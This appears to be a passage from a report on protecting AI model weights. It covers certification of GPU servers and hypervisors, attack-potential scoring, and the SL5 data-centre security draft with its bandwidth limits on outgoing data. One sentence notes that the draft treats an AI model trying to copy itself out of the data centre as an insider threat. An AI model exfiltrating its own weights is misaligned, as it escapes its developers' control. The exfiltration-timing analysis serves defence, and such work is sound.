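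| A guarded building | Audits and attempted break-ins | An intruder or insider whom the guards miss |

The GPU driver in B's guest deserves as much attention as the one in A's, because B can install any driver, including one written to attack the GPU. Such a driver might try to plant code in the GPU's firmware and leave it there for the next tenant. The platform certificate would help A most against this attack, because the profile lists attacks by tenant software and lasting changes to firmware as threats, and the evaluator's attempts to overwrite firmware could include the GPU's. The certificate would not help here if the manufacturer left the GPUs outside the boundary.

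No two tenants use the same GPU at once in this example, so separation inside a GPU mostly means keeping one tenant's data from the next. A might give up two GPUs, and the company might assign them to B an hour later. The company needs to reset and clear them before B's guest starts, and it can check the result with NIAP's disk test, adapted to GPU memory. If A and B shared a GPU, A would also depend on NVIDIA's partitioning, and neither certificate covers how that partitioning divides the memory.

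The switches between the GPUs must also keep A's group of four apart from B's. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager program configures these groups. If it runs on the SUSE host, the operator has added unevaluated software to the certified system. If it runs in a third virtual machine, an attacker who takes over that machine might be able to join the two groups. The platform certificate may cover the integrity of the switches' firmware, but not whether the switches are configured correctly.

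Running the container runtime inside the guest does not protect A from its own containers. If A runs a monitoring tool in one container and the serving program in another, a compromised tool that escapes its container can reach the weights without breaking any certified function. A could move the tool to a separate guest with no GPU, where the hypervisor's certificate would cover the separation.

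The most awkward conflict concerns trust in the cloud company's administrators. Both certificates depend on the assumption that they are honest, which A cannot confirm. Confidential computing would remove much of the need for that trust. But on an Intel server it requires TDX, and the only Intel processors in SUSE's evaluation, the Cascade Lake family, do not support TDX. The company would have to use a newer processor and almost certainly a newer kernel, which would take the server outside SUSE's certified configuration.

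That would probably be a good trade for A, because bribing an administrator is a simpler way to get the weights than finding an unknown flaw in KVM, and the newer system may still have most of the same protections. But A would be relying on attestation and outside research instead of a laboratory's findings, and the company could no longer cite the hypervisor's certificate for this server.

### A draft security target that includes the accelerators

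A certificate for this server would be more useful if the GPUs and the software that assigns them were part of one product. The following draft covers the main points of a security target for that product.

The product boundary includes the server's processors, main board, management controller and firmware. It also includes the eight GPUs with their memory and firmware, the switches between them, the hypervisor, and the software that assigns GPUs and configures the switches. The security target gives a model and version for each part. The boundary excludes everything inside the guests, including GPU drivers, container runtimes and serving programs. It also excludes the key-management service and the building.

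**Assumptions.** The environment must meet these conditions:

- The manufacturers' signing and attestation keys are secure.
- Nobody tampered with the server before delivery.
- The building keeps attackers away from the processors, memory and links.
- The key service releases a model's key only to a guest with an acceptable attestation report from a server on an approved list.
- Two administrators with different roles do not conspire.
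- The owner of the weights controls what runs in its own guest.

The draft treats tenants, GPU drivers and individual administrators as possible attackers, so the product needs functions that withstand attacks from them.

**Functions.** The table pairs each function with existing requirements that a developer could adapt and a test that a laboratory could run.

| The product must | Possible basis | Test |
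|---|---|---|
| Assign each GPU to no more than one guest at a time | FDP_ACC.1, FDP_ACF.1 | Try to assign one GPU to two guests |
| Keep the host, other guests and other devices out of an assigned GPU's memory | FDP_ACC.1, FDP_ACF.1 | Try to read a known pattern from each of them |
| Clear all GPU memory before reassignment, including caches, registers and local memory | FDP_RIP.1 | Fill each kind of memory, reassign the GPU and search for the pattern |
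| Carry GPU traffic only between GPUs of the same guest | FDP_IFC.1, FDP_IFF.1 | Send data to another guest's GPU, with normal and deliberately altered requests |
| Run only approved firmware on every component, and refuse older versions with known flaws | FPT_ROT_EXT.2, FPT_TUD_EXT.2 | Install altered and outdated firmware |
| Prevent debug functions from exposing guests' data | FMT_LIM.1, FMT_LIM.2 | Try every documented debug command while a model is running |
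| Report the versions and settings of the processor, GPUs, switches and hypervisor together | A new requirement | Substitute a report from a GPU in another server |
| Require two roles to change GPU assignments or switch settings | FMT_SMR.2, with a new rule for joint approval | Attempt each change with one role |

The test with a substituted report is modelled on the TEE.fail attack, and the search of local memory would catch a leak like LeftoverLocals.

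The draft excludes physical attacks because current server processors do not resist a memory-bus interposer. It also does not cover A's serving program, so A still needs its own limits on outgoing data.

This product would be difficult to certify in the United States. atsec reports that NIAP expects a product to claim every profile that applies to its core functions. This product would seem to need both the platform and the virtualization profiles, but NIAP does not allow both in one configuration. The platform profile also requires exact conformance, so a developer could not add the requirements for GPU memory and switches. NIAP would have to write a new profile or extend the existing ones.

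A developer could go to a certification body that accepts security targets without a profile, as NVIDIA did in the Netherlands for its car hypervisor. That certificate is at EAL4, a level at which the laboratory needs access to the source code of the security functions. For this server, that code would include much of the GPU's firmware, so a server maker would need NVIDIA's cooperation to complete the evaluation.

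## What evaluators test and how long the result holds

The SUSE and DRIVE OS certificates are both at EAL4, the fourth of seven evaluation assurance levels. At a higher level, the laboratory examines more evidence and simulates attacks by a more capable attacker. The product doesn't need more security functions or a wider boundary to reach a higher level.

### From the security target to the certificate

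The laboratory starts with the security target, since every later step checks the product against it. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) catalogues how evaluations go wrong, drawing on public documents and Patel's experience as an evaluator at a US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. One common mistake is to include other companies' components in the evaluation, because the developer then has to supply evidence it may be unable to get. A server maker would run this risk if it put NVIDIA's GPUs inside the evaluation boundary.

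The laboratory then reads the design documents, which describe the product's external interfaces and its internal parts. At EAL4 it also examines some of the source code. It may visit the developer's offices to check whether programmers follow the written procedures, such as those for controlling changes to the code.

Evaluators install the product by following the developer's instructions. Patel reports that steps are sometimes missing or in the wrong order, and that a mistake can force the evaluator to reset the device and start again. Some settings are lost when the device restarts, so evaluators restart it and check them. A busy administrator is likely to make more mistakes than an evaluator who has the security target at hand.

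For its own testing, SUSE adapted two existing collections of Linux tests, according to BSI. One of them, audit-test, was designed for systems that use SELinux, which is disabled on the certified system. SUSE dropped the tests it considered irrelevant and explained why the remaining failures did not matter. After a late bug fix to the kernel and the remote-login software, it repeated only some of the tests on the final version, so the other results come from a slightly different version than the one on the certificate.

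The laboratory also has to test the product independently. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the current edition of the evaluation methodology, allows the laboratory to repeat a sample of the developer's tests. The sample must represent the different interfaces and hardware platforms, and the developer should not know in advance exactly what it contains. If the tests are automated, running them all is usually easier.

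The atsec laboratory did this for SUSE on all four processor families. The numbers varied slightly between platforms:

| Group of tests | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| SUSE's automated audit-test suite | 338 |
| Encrypted network connections | 16 |
| Login modules | 9 |
| Miscellaneous | 5 |

About nine in ten of these tests came from SUSE's own suite. Repeating them provides good evidence that SUSE reported its results honestly, but reveals little that SUSE had not thought to test. The laboratory's own tests included checks that the system rejects weak encryption algorithms and locks accounts after failed logins.

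Many security tests check that a product refuses something. Patel points out that a refusal is harder to document than a success. If a server rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows only that the connection closed. The server might have closed it for an unrelated reason, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

### Searching for vulnerabilities

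The last main step is vulnerability analysis, in which the evaluators look for ways around the security functions and try them. Common Criteria gives them a checklist with five categories: bypassing a function, tampering with it, attacking it directly (for example by guessing passwords), monitoring the product for leaks, and exploiting misuse or unclear instructions. Bypassing includes reading unprotected memory and changing something after it is checked but before it is used. The 2026 flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit was of the latter type.

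For SUSE, the evaluators searched MITRE's database of known flaws, SUSE's support site and Google, and then ran ten penetration test cases. These included sending malformed messages to the kernel, checking for known processor flaws, and fuzzing the hypervisor on Intel machines. The evaluators found no deviation from the expected results. But BSI notes that several of the tests only measured how much of the system an attacker could reach, for instance by listing programs that run with special privileges, without trying to break anything.

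Ten test cases are few for a system this large. BSI does not report how long the fuzzing ran or how much of the hypervisor's code it exercised, so a customer can't tell whether the tests would have found a well-hidden escape vulnerability.

Evaluators search for known flaws by component name, so they will miss the published flaws of an old library if nobody has told them that the product contains it. Patel recommends that developers disclose a full inventory of components. Beyond known flaws, the depth of the analysis depends on the evaluators' skill and remaining time, and the developer chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel had less direct experience of vulnerability analysis than of other steps and relies more on published research for this criticism.

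The public certification report rarely shows which functions the laboratory tested most thoroughly.

### The seven levels and their attackers

Each assurance level combines requirements for design documents, development, testing and vulnerability analysis. The table shows some of what each level adds and the strongest attacker it covers.

| Level | Examples of added evidence | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
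| EAL1 | Basic interface description, independent tests | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design, developer's tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests, security of the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design, some source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a more rigorous notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formal description of the design | High |

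"Basic" and the other ratings refer to attack potential, a measure of how much effort an attack takes. The methodology scores an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity, and equipment it requires. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes similar factors for physical devices.

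Suppose that an expert rents a virtual machine on a SUSE server and wants to escape from it to steal another tenant's weights. The expert needs just under three months to find a flaw in the hypervisor and write a working attack. On the methodology's general scale, the score would be:

| Factor | In this attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than two months, up to three | 10 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
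| Knowledge of the product | Public, because the source code is open | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited, because the expert can practise on a private copy | 0 |
| Equipment | An ordinary server | 0 |
| **Total** | | **16** |

A total up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and anything higher is beyond High. An EAL4 product has to resist attacks that score up to 13. A laboratory that found this flaw could record it as a residual vulnerability and still pass the product. If the expert needed only a month, the time would count for 4 points instead of 10, the total would be 10, and the product would fail until the developer fixed the flaw.

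EAL4 therefore roughly corresponds to resisting RAND's OC2 attacker, a lone professional. An OC3 team could carry out the 16-point attack, and OC4 and OC5 operations have a state's resources.

Even EAL7 doesn't require a product to resist every attack a state can carry out. An attack that takes one expert more than six months gets 19 points for time and 6 for expertise, which already puts it beyond High, the highest attack potential that any level requires a product to resist. A product that resists everything up to High is still much harder to break.

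Other countries may also recognise a certificate only in part. European countries in the SOGIS agreement recognise SUSE's certificate in full. Under the worldwide arrangement, the CCRA, other countries recognise it only up to EAL2, plus the requirement on handling reports of flaws. A CCRA member outside Europe therefore need only accept the certificate as evidence of resistance to Basic attackers. Even within SOGIS, countries recognise levels above EAL4 only in special fields, such as smart cards and the devices that ENISA's guidance covers.

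### The US approach without levels

The United States has replaced assurance levels with exact conformance. A product must meet every mandatory requirement of a protection profile and add none of its own, and the laboratory runs the tests that the profile prescribes. The evaluations of Red Hat and SUSE, both versions of Linux, show how much this changes the work.

| | SUSE, EAL4 | Red Hat, exact conformance |
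|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | SUSE documented its tests and linked them to the design | No evidence required |
| Laboratory's tests | SUSE's suite, plus tests that the laboratory devised | Tests based on the profile's procedures |
| Design documents | Separate documents, down to internal subsystems | Interface descriptions in the security target and user guidance |
| Vulnerability search | Attackers up to Enhanced-Basic | No specific search for flaws that were not "obvious" |

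The last row comes from a caveat in the National Information Assurance Partnership's report on Red Hat. A flaw is "obvious" if somebody can easily exploit it with minimal understanding of the product, technical skill and resources. A virtual-machine escape that takes an expert three months is far from obvious in this sense, as are most attacks that would worry a company with valuable weights.

Under exact conformance, laboratories test competing products with the same procedures, so buyers can compare the results more easily than two EAL4 certificates with different security targets. Laboratories also have less freedom to skip an awkward test. Red Hat's independent testing took about four months, from July to October 2024.

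But a fixed list favours tests that are easy to run on every product. Patel gives the example of a device that can act as both server and client on a network. Evaluators can test the server side thoroughly from their own computer, but to test the client side they may have to copy tools onto the device. Other tests need a failure that nobody can trigger from outside, so the laboratory has to test a modified version of the product.

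The prescribed tests also check requirements one at a time, so they tend to miss problems that arise when functions interact. On an AI host, a laboratory might test memory clearing and device reassignment separately but never test what happens if a guest crashes while the hypervisor is resetting that guest's GPU. An EAL4 laboratory has more freedom to try such a combination, but it might not.

### Flaws in products that passed

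Serious flaws have been found in certified products, including some certified at high assurance levels. *sec-certs* (2023), a study by the project behind the certification index of the same name, gives ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail as examples. Each let attackers recover private keys that the products were meant to protect. Patel notes that ROCA affected chips whose evaluations had covered attackers with High potential. An AI company might keep the keys that protect its weights in a similar chip, so it has reason to plan for replacing them even if the chip has a high assurance level.

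Other failures took little skill to exploit. Patel cites earlier research showing that an attacker could defeat a certified payment-card PIN entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to an internal wire. The evaluators had apparently never considered such a simple attack.

Individual cases don't show how common such flaws are, so *sec-certs* automatically analyzed tens of thousands of certification documents. The researchers trained models to match certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and to identify which certified products refer to one another. These references are useful because a flaw in one certified chip may affect many products that contain it. The researchers then applied the method to four well-known vulnerabilities.

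The study also found that products with certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is a useful clue for buyers, but the requirements may not be the cause. Simpler products might have both different requirements and fewer flaws. A database of published flaws contains only flaws that somebody has found and reported, so an obscure hypervisor could have a clean record because nobody has studied it. Automatic matching also introduces errors, because the same product may appear under different names.

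An analysis of certified products alone also can't establish whether certification makes products safer. Researchers would have to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones that have had as much attention from attackers. Patel's catalogue doesn't settle the question either, because it describes kinds of failure without estimating how often they happen.

### Twenty-nine months for the H100

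Certification can take so long that a product is no longer the newest of its kind when it passes. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), a copy of the official list of modules in laboratory testing, shows that the H100 GPU joined the list on 22 February 2024. NIST validated the GPU's cryptography 29 months later, on 28 July 2026. The H100 was still on the list in August 2025, so at least 18 of those months passed before the laboratory's report moved it to the next stage.

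A place on the testing list is not evidence that a module is secure, though vendors sometimes advertise it. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) describes the list as a marketing service for vendors. To appear on it, a vendor must have a contract with a laboratory and deliver the module and its documents. NIST has no detailed information about the module at that stage.

NVIDIA's Vera module got through the later stages more quickly. NIST validated it on 23 November under certificate 5600, three months after it joined the review queue. That period doesn't include the laboratory's testing, so it isn't comparable with the H100's 29 months.

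Common Criteria evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. SUSE's probably took more than a year and a half, since it used version 3.1 of the standard and the laboratory finished its work in February 2026. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) gives 30 June 2024 as the last day to start an evaluation under that version, or the end of 2026 for evaluations under exact conformance.

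### Patches and five-year certificates

SUSE's certificate is valid until 23 February 2031, but only for the listed versions of the kernel and other packages. Developers will find flaws in these packages long before then. Each time SUSE releases a fix, an operator must either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers know about.

BSI advises SUSE's customers to use certified updates when they are available. When they aren't, it advises customers to ask SUSE to have the update certified, and to decide in the meantime whether to install it or protect the system in some other way. For a host with valuable weights, installing the fix is usually the better choice, because it removes a publicly known vulnerability and leaves nearly all of the code the laboratory tested unchanged. An operator whose contract requires the certified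 version may need its own customer's permission first.

The developer can bring the certificate up to date through a process called assurance continuity, which has three main forms:

- **Maintenance** extends the certificate to a new version if the changes are minor. The developer describes the changes and their effect on security.
- **Re-certification** involves a new evaluation of the parts affected by larger changes. It can also renew the certificate's validity.
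- **Re-assessment** tests the same version against current attacks.

SUSE has to apply for any of this, and usually has to pay. It also has to tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability that it or anyone else finds in the certified product. BSI can revoke the certificate, especially if an exploitable vulnerability becomes known, but does not promise to do so.

A device can also leave its evaluated configuration without a version change, for example when an administrator relaxes a setting to solve an urgent problem and forgets to restore it. Patel suggests that products include a command that reports whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration. Attestation could perform part of this check on an AI host if someone published the expected measurements for each certified version.

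### The European scheme

EUCC, the common EU scheme, has replaced the national ones. BSI issued SUSE's certificate under the old German scheme on 24 February 2026, three days before the deadline for new national certificates, so a later re-certification would probably fall under EUCC.

EUCC has two levels of its own, "substantial" and "high". The regulation that created it, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, defines them by the attacker rating used in the vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" covers Basic attackers, and "high" starts at Enhanced-Basic. An operating system evaluated like SUSE's could therefore get a "high" certificate even with a flaw that one expert could exploit after three months' work. A buyer should check the attacker rating as well as the level.

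Certificates are normally valid for up to five years, as SUSE's is. The holder has to monitor for vulnerabilities, analyse how serious they are, and report any that affect the product to the certification body.

The most useful change for operators is that a developer can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product. If the developer later has to fix a serious flaw in the certified part, it can release the patch while the laboratory evaluates the change. Customers can install the patch without waiting for the evaluation, but the certificate doesn't cover the new version until the laboratory and the certification body have finished.

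### Faster attacks on old versions

An attack-potential score can become outdated even if nobody changes the product. The 16 points in the example above are based on an expert needing almost three months. If a widely available AI model let a proficient programmer do the same work in a week, the time would count for 1 point and the expertise for 3, for a total of 4, which is Basic. A flaw that was compatible with an EAL4 certificate would now be too easy to exploit even for EAL2.

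The result is similar if the attacker needs an AI model that its developer has not released publicly. A laboratory might class such a model as bespoke equipment, which adds 7 points. The total of 11 would still be within the range an EAL4 product must resist.

Under the Common Criteria rules for combining certified components, evaluators normally don't have to reconsider old, publicly known vulnerabilities in a component, but they do if a new technology has made one of them significantly easier to exploit. A sufficiently capable AI model would be such a technology. However, the rule applies only when somebody pays for a new evaluation, so it doesn't affect a certificate that a company keeps using without one.

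Faster exploitation is a particular problem for certified versions that stay unchanged. When a developer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and then write an attack. If they can do this in hours instead of weeks, an operator who waits three months for a certified update is exposed for nearly all of that time.

Developers can also use AI models to find and fix flaws before an evaluation, and laboratories could run the same search on every patched version, which might make frequent re-assessment affordable. A certificate with a recent re-assessment would then be much stronger evidence of security than one whose only vulnerability analysis is four years old, even if both are formally valid.

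The evaluation methodology explicitly excludes weaknesses in encryption algorithms from vulnerability analysis. The laboratory checks whether the product implements an algorithm correctly but does not assess whether the algorithm itself is sound. FIPS 140-3 testing similarly assumes that the approved algorithms are sound.

BSI's list of the cryptography in SUSE's certified system gives every rated mechanism a security level above 120 bits, the threshold below which BSI no longer considers cryptography generally secure. A new mathematical attack could make those ratings wrong even if the product doesn't change. For agreeing on keys over a network, the list contains only the older Diffie-Hellman method and its elliptic-curve version, not post-quantum methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. An operator who wants to protect weight transfers with post-quantum methods will therefore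 have to leave the certified configuration or wait for SUSE to get another one certified.

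## Standards, audits and laws for a whole AI data centre

Product certificates don't cover the building, the staff or most of the network, which are the customer's responsibility. Control catalogues cover all of these. They list controls, which are safeguards that an organisation has to put in place and keep working. The best-known catalogue is NIST's SP 800-53.

### How controls differ from product requirements

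A Common Criteria requirement describes what a product does, whereas a control describes a result that an organisation must achieve, using any mix of products, procedures and people. For example, control AC-3(2) requires two people to approve certain sensitive actions. A company could meet it with a key service that checks two signatures or a safe with two locks.

Control assessors read documents, interview staff and test mechanisms on the running system. For a hypervisor, they might check which version the company runs, how quickly it applies patches and who can log in. They would rarely spend weeks sending the hypervisor malformed requests, as a product laboratory might. But they can find an administrator account belonging to someone who left the company last year, which no product laboratory would see.

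Each kind of assessment can supply evidence that the other lacks. NIAP's virtualization profile assumes a guarded building and trustworthy administrators, but the product laboratory checks neither. SP 800-53 has families of controls on premises and personnel, so an assessment against it can support both assumptions. An assessor judging whether two tenants are isolated can also use the hypervisor's certificate as evidence. Neither assessment is likely to establish that a GPU erases its memory between tenants unless somebody writes a requirement for it.

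### How an overlay works

SP 800-53 has to suit a tax office as well as a weapons laboratory, so many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. NIST also publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. Its writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, is an overlay. The table shows how it changes five controls.

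| Control | What the catalogue requires | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| SC-49 | Hardware that separates chosen security domains | The domains are the accelerator's secure area and the host |
| SC-29 | Diverse technology for chosen components | The components are network encryptors, from at least two suppliers |
| SC-28(3) | Protected storage for cryptographic keys | Storage in the accelerator's hardware, closed to the host |
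| AC-3(2) | Two people's approval for chosen actions | Emphasis on actions involving weights and their keys, with at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted staff |
| SC-7(10) | Preventing data theft, with tests at chosen intervals | A hardware limit on outgoing data |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. The draft doesn't specify how often a company must test whether data can leave, so the company chooses the interval and could comply with the control as written by testing every ten years.

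### The state of NIST's AI overlays

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI. The project was first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old name.

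COSIS has five planned use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. Only the predictive AI use case has anything like a draft, which is an annotated outline from January 2026. In October, the project's page had only the descriptions from an August 2025 concept paper for the other four.

The project appears to be late. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release full drafts of the methodology and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish all the overlays in 2027. The project's page listed neither draft in October.

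NIST also plans to release the overlay for developers third, although it is the most relevant to protecting frontier weights. The examples in the predictive overlay are a system that forecasts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Its possible controls include preventing data theft, protecting stored data and isolating processes, but the people who would steal a company's résumé-screening model are different from those who would steal a frontier model.

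NIST assumes that organisations using the overlays have already implemented the moderate baseline. That assumption is hard to justify for weights that a foreign state might spend years trying to steal, and NIST has asked for comments on it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the high baseline instead, and documenting where the links between accelerators need different controls. The final SL5 overlay is supposed to build on Impact Level 6, an even stricter set of US Defense Department requirements.

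Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have finished a related overlay, which tailors 60 controls for high-performance computing, including both scientific supercomputers and machines that train AI models. It too starts from the moderate baseline. An AI company could use it now, although an AI data centre differs from a scientific one in important ways.

In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe how AI data centres differ from other data centres. AI data centres have more accelerators, rely more on containers and answer requests from the public through a gateway. Their operators, tenants and model owners may also distrust one another. Guo and Tomlinson found a lack of established security standards and guidelines specific to AI data centres. Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, power and cooling, the supply chain and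 personnel to a separate project, so it omits many of the same things as a product certificate.

### The attacker and the assets in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft covers more of the data centre. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and does not list everything SL5 needs.

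The attacker is the strongest in RAND's study, an OC5 operation that can last several years. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it.

The draft covers not only weights but also research that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to train an imitation. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as a kind of insider. Many defences against spies would work against such a model too, but this version has no measures designed specifically for it.

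### Weight enclaves and the building around them

The draft divides the company's computers into three areas:

1. The outside world, which includes the internet and the company's ordinary offices.
2. The SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. Researchers and AI models can run experiments here.
3. Weight enclaves inside the SL5 Network, which contain every system that needs direct access to the protected weights, for training, inference or studying the model's internals.

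Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. If a model designs an experiment, the experiment runs outside the enclave on a confined machine. These rules remove many of the programs that an attacker could exploit to reach the weights. They would also slow down researchers, who are used to changing a few lines and trying again.

The draft is a design for a company's most sensitive internal models. The SL5 Network has no outside connections, so the company can't use it to serve a model to the public over the internet. The two-tenant cloud server with SUSE Linux would not fit this design either, because its second tenant is a stranger.

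All computers on the SL5 Network must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to rules based on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. A Red Zone normally has no windows, and wireless devices are forbidden. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Computers leak faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the room needs shielding. Racks in the enclaves also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

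ICD 705 was not written for halls full of accelerators, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to need an additional overlay for AI. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk by one of them, Luis Cosio, on an AI overlay called AI705.

The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Vetting includes a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company repeats the vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a private company cannot search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues regard it as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme that would cover personnel as well as hardware, software and facilities.

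### Requirements and sample tests for accelerators

The draft requires accelerators to protect the weights even from a compromised host, which NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can't do without help from the CPU. Each accelerator needs an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Accelerators must use these keys to authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host to confirm their identities. They must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, check a signature on every program before running it, and encrypt all data they send one another.

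Companies have to put these features into purchase contracts while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Only a few customers buy enough accelerators to influence the design, so a smaller company would have to rely on a larger one asking for the same features.

Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample of the accelerators to check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerators reject unsigned firmware. These tests are the part of the draft closest to a product evaluation, and no laboratory has published a comparable evaluation of a data-centre GPU.

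The draft doesn't specify a sample size. If a design flaw affects every chip, a good test of one chip can find it. Sampling works much less well against an attacker who alters a few chips in transit. If 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one, and the company would have to test about 2,600 for a 95 percent chance. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, a hidden back door might not affect any of the three functions under test. The draft therefore also calls for physical inspection, for instance with X-rays, and for control of the supply chain.

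### Two encryptors in series

The SL5 Network may cover several sites. Where a link leaves a site, the draft requires at least two network encryptors, devices that encrypt all traffic passing through them. The first encrypts outgoing data and the second encrypts it again, so an attacker who intercepts the traffic would have to break both layers to read it. Two matching devices at the other site remove the layers in reverse order.

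The two encryptors must come from different suppliers, and each must have a FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or higher. If one supplier has made a mistake in its firmware, the other has probably not made the same one. This principle comes from the NSA's rules for protecting classified data with commercial products.

Products from different suppliers may still share a weakness. Both suppliers could use the same open-source cryptographic library or buy the same chip, and both probably use the same approved algorithms, so a mathematical attack on one algorithm could break both layers. The draft defines "different suppliers" only as different manufacturers. A company could also ask its two suppliers for the evidence of independence that NSA requires when one manufacturer supplies both layers.

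Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even two encryptors are enough against this attacker. They leave open whether companies need the encryptors that the NSA certifies for government use, which private companies normally can't buy. The draft also prohibits direct network connections between weight enclaves.

### How long a bandwidth limit delays a thief

The draft's most distinctive measure is a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware at the boundary enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an attacker controls every computer inside. The draft doesn't set a figure, so each company chooses one that suits the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

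Copying *S* bytes of weights over an outgoing link that carries *B* bits per second takes at least 8*S*/*B* seconds. A thief would need about 93 days to copy one terabyte of weights at one megabit per second, but only a little over two hours over an ordinary gigabit link.

A delay of 93 days gives the company time to notice the theft, which would be conspicuous because it would fill the link and leave no room for legitimate traffic. An attacker who could use only a tenth of the link without attracting attention would need about two and a half years.

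The limit becomes much weaker if the secret is smaller or there is more than one way out:

| Case | Data to steal | Total outgoing rate | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, one exit | 1 terabyte | 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 1 megabit per second | 23 days |
| The original model, ten exits | 1 terabyte | 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
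| Small model, one exit | 10 gigabytes | 1 megabit per second | 22 hours |
| Secret adapter for a public model | 100 megabytes | 1 megabit per second | 13 minutes |

A thief could realistically compress the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 usually makes a model slightly worse but still useful, and the enclave has all the computing power needed for the conversion. The row with ten exits shows why the limit has to apply to the enclave's total traffic. A company that adds a second link for backups and a third for monitoring triples the rate unless it divides the original allowance among all three.

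The attacker that the draft describes also has time to steal data slowly. An operation that lasts five years could steal a terabyte at only 51 kilobits per second. To protect a terabyte for that long with a bandwidth limit alone, the company would have to set the limit below this rate. It might decide this is unnecessary because a five-year-old model will have lost most of its value.

A low bandwidth limit also restricts what the company can do with its own model. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second. Running 10,000 such agents outside the enclave requires 16 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte can leave in under six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from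 its answers or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

The calculation assumes that the thief wants the weights themselves. In the 93 days it takes to copy a terabyte of weights, the same link could carry about 250 billion tokens of the model's answers. A rival could train an imitation on those answers, a method called distillation. The draft acknowledges that its limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Otherwise, the company needs other controls.

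Disks are another way around the limit. Transfers too large for it have to travel on encrypted physical media, so someone has to legitimately carry the weights out of the building. The security of those transfers depends on the encryption keys, the escorts and the two people who approve each one.

This rule conflicts with how some companies train large models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can work on one model almost in real time. The SL5 draft might make such training impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day by disk.

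### The site's own officer as accreditation authority

Before an intelligence agency uses a secure room, a government official has to accredit it. The SL5 draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or the manager responsible for the site's security. Under Common Criteria, the developer, the laboratory and the certification body are separate. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

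Starting this way is practical because no outside body has experience of accrediting AI data centres to SL5, and the site's own officer knows the building better than a visitor would. Outside inspectors would also learn the layout, the alarm system and the bandwidth limits, and a spy could get that information from them.

But the officer works for the company that wants to open the site. If a cluster costs billions of dollars and one wall fails its shielding test, the officer will face pressure to accept the wall. An outside body could refuse accreditation without risking its own budget or a colleague's anger. It would also see several companies' sites, so it could notice if one company's "strict" limit was a hundred times looser than another's. Customers or governments could compare the results across companies.

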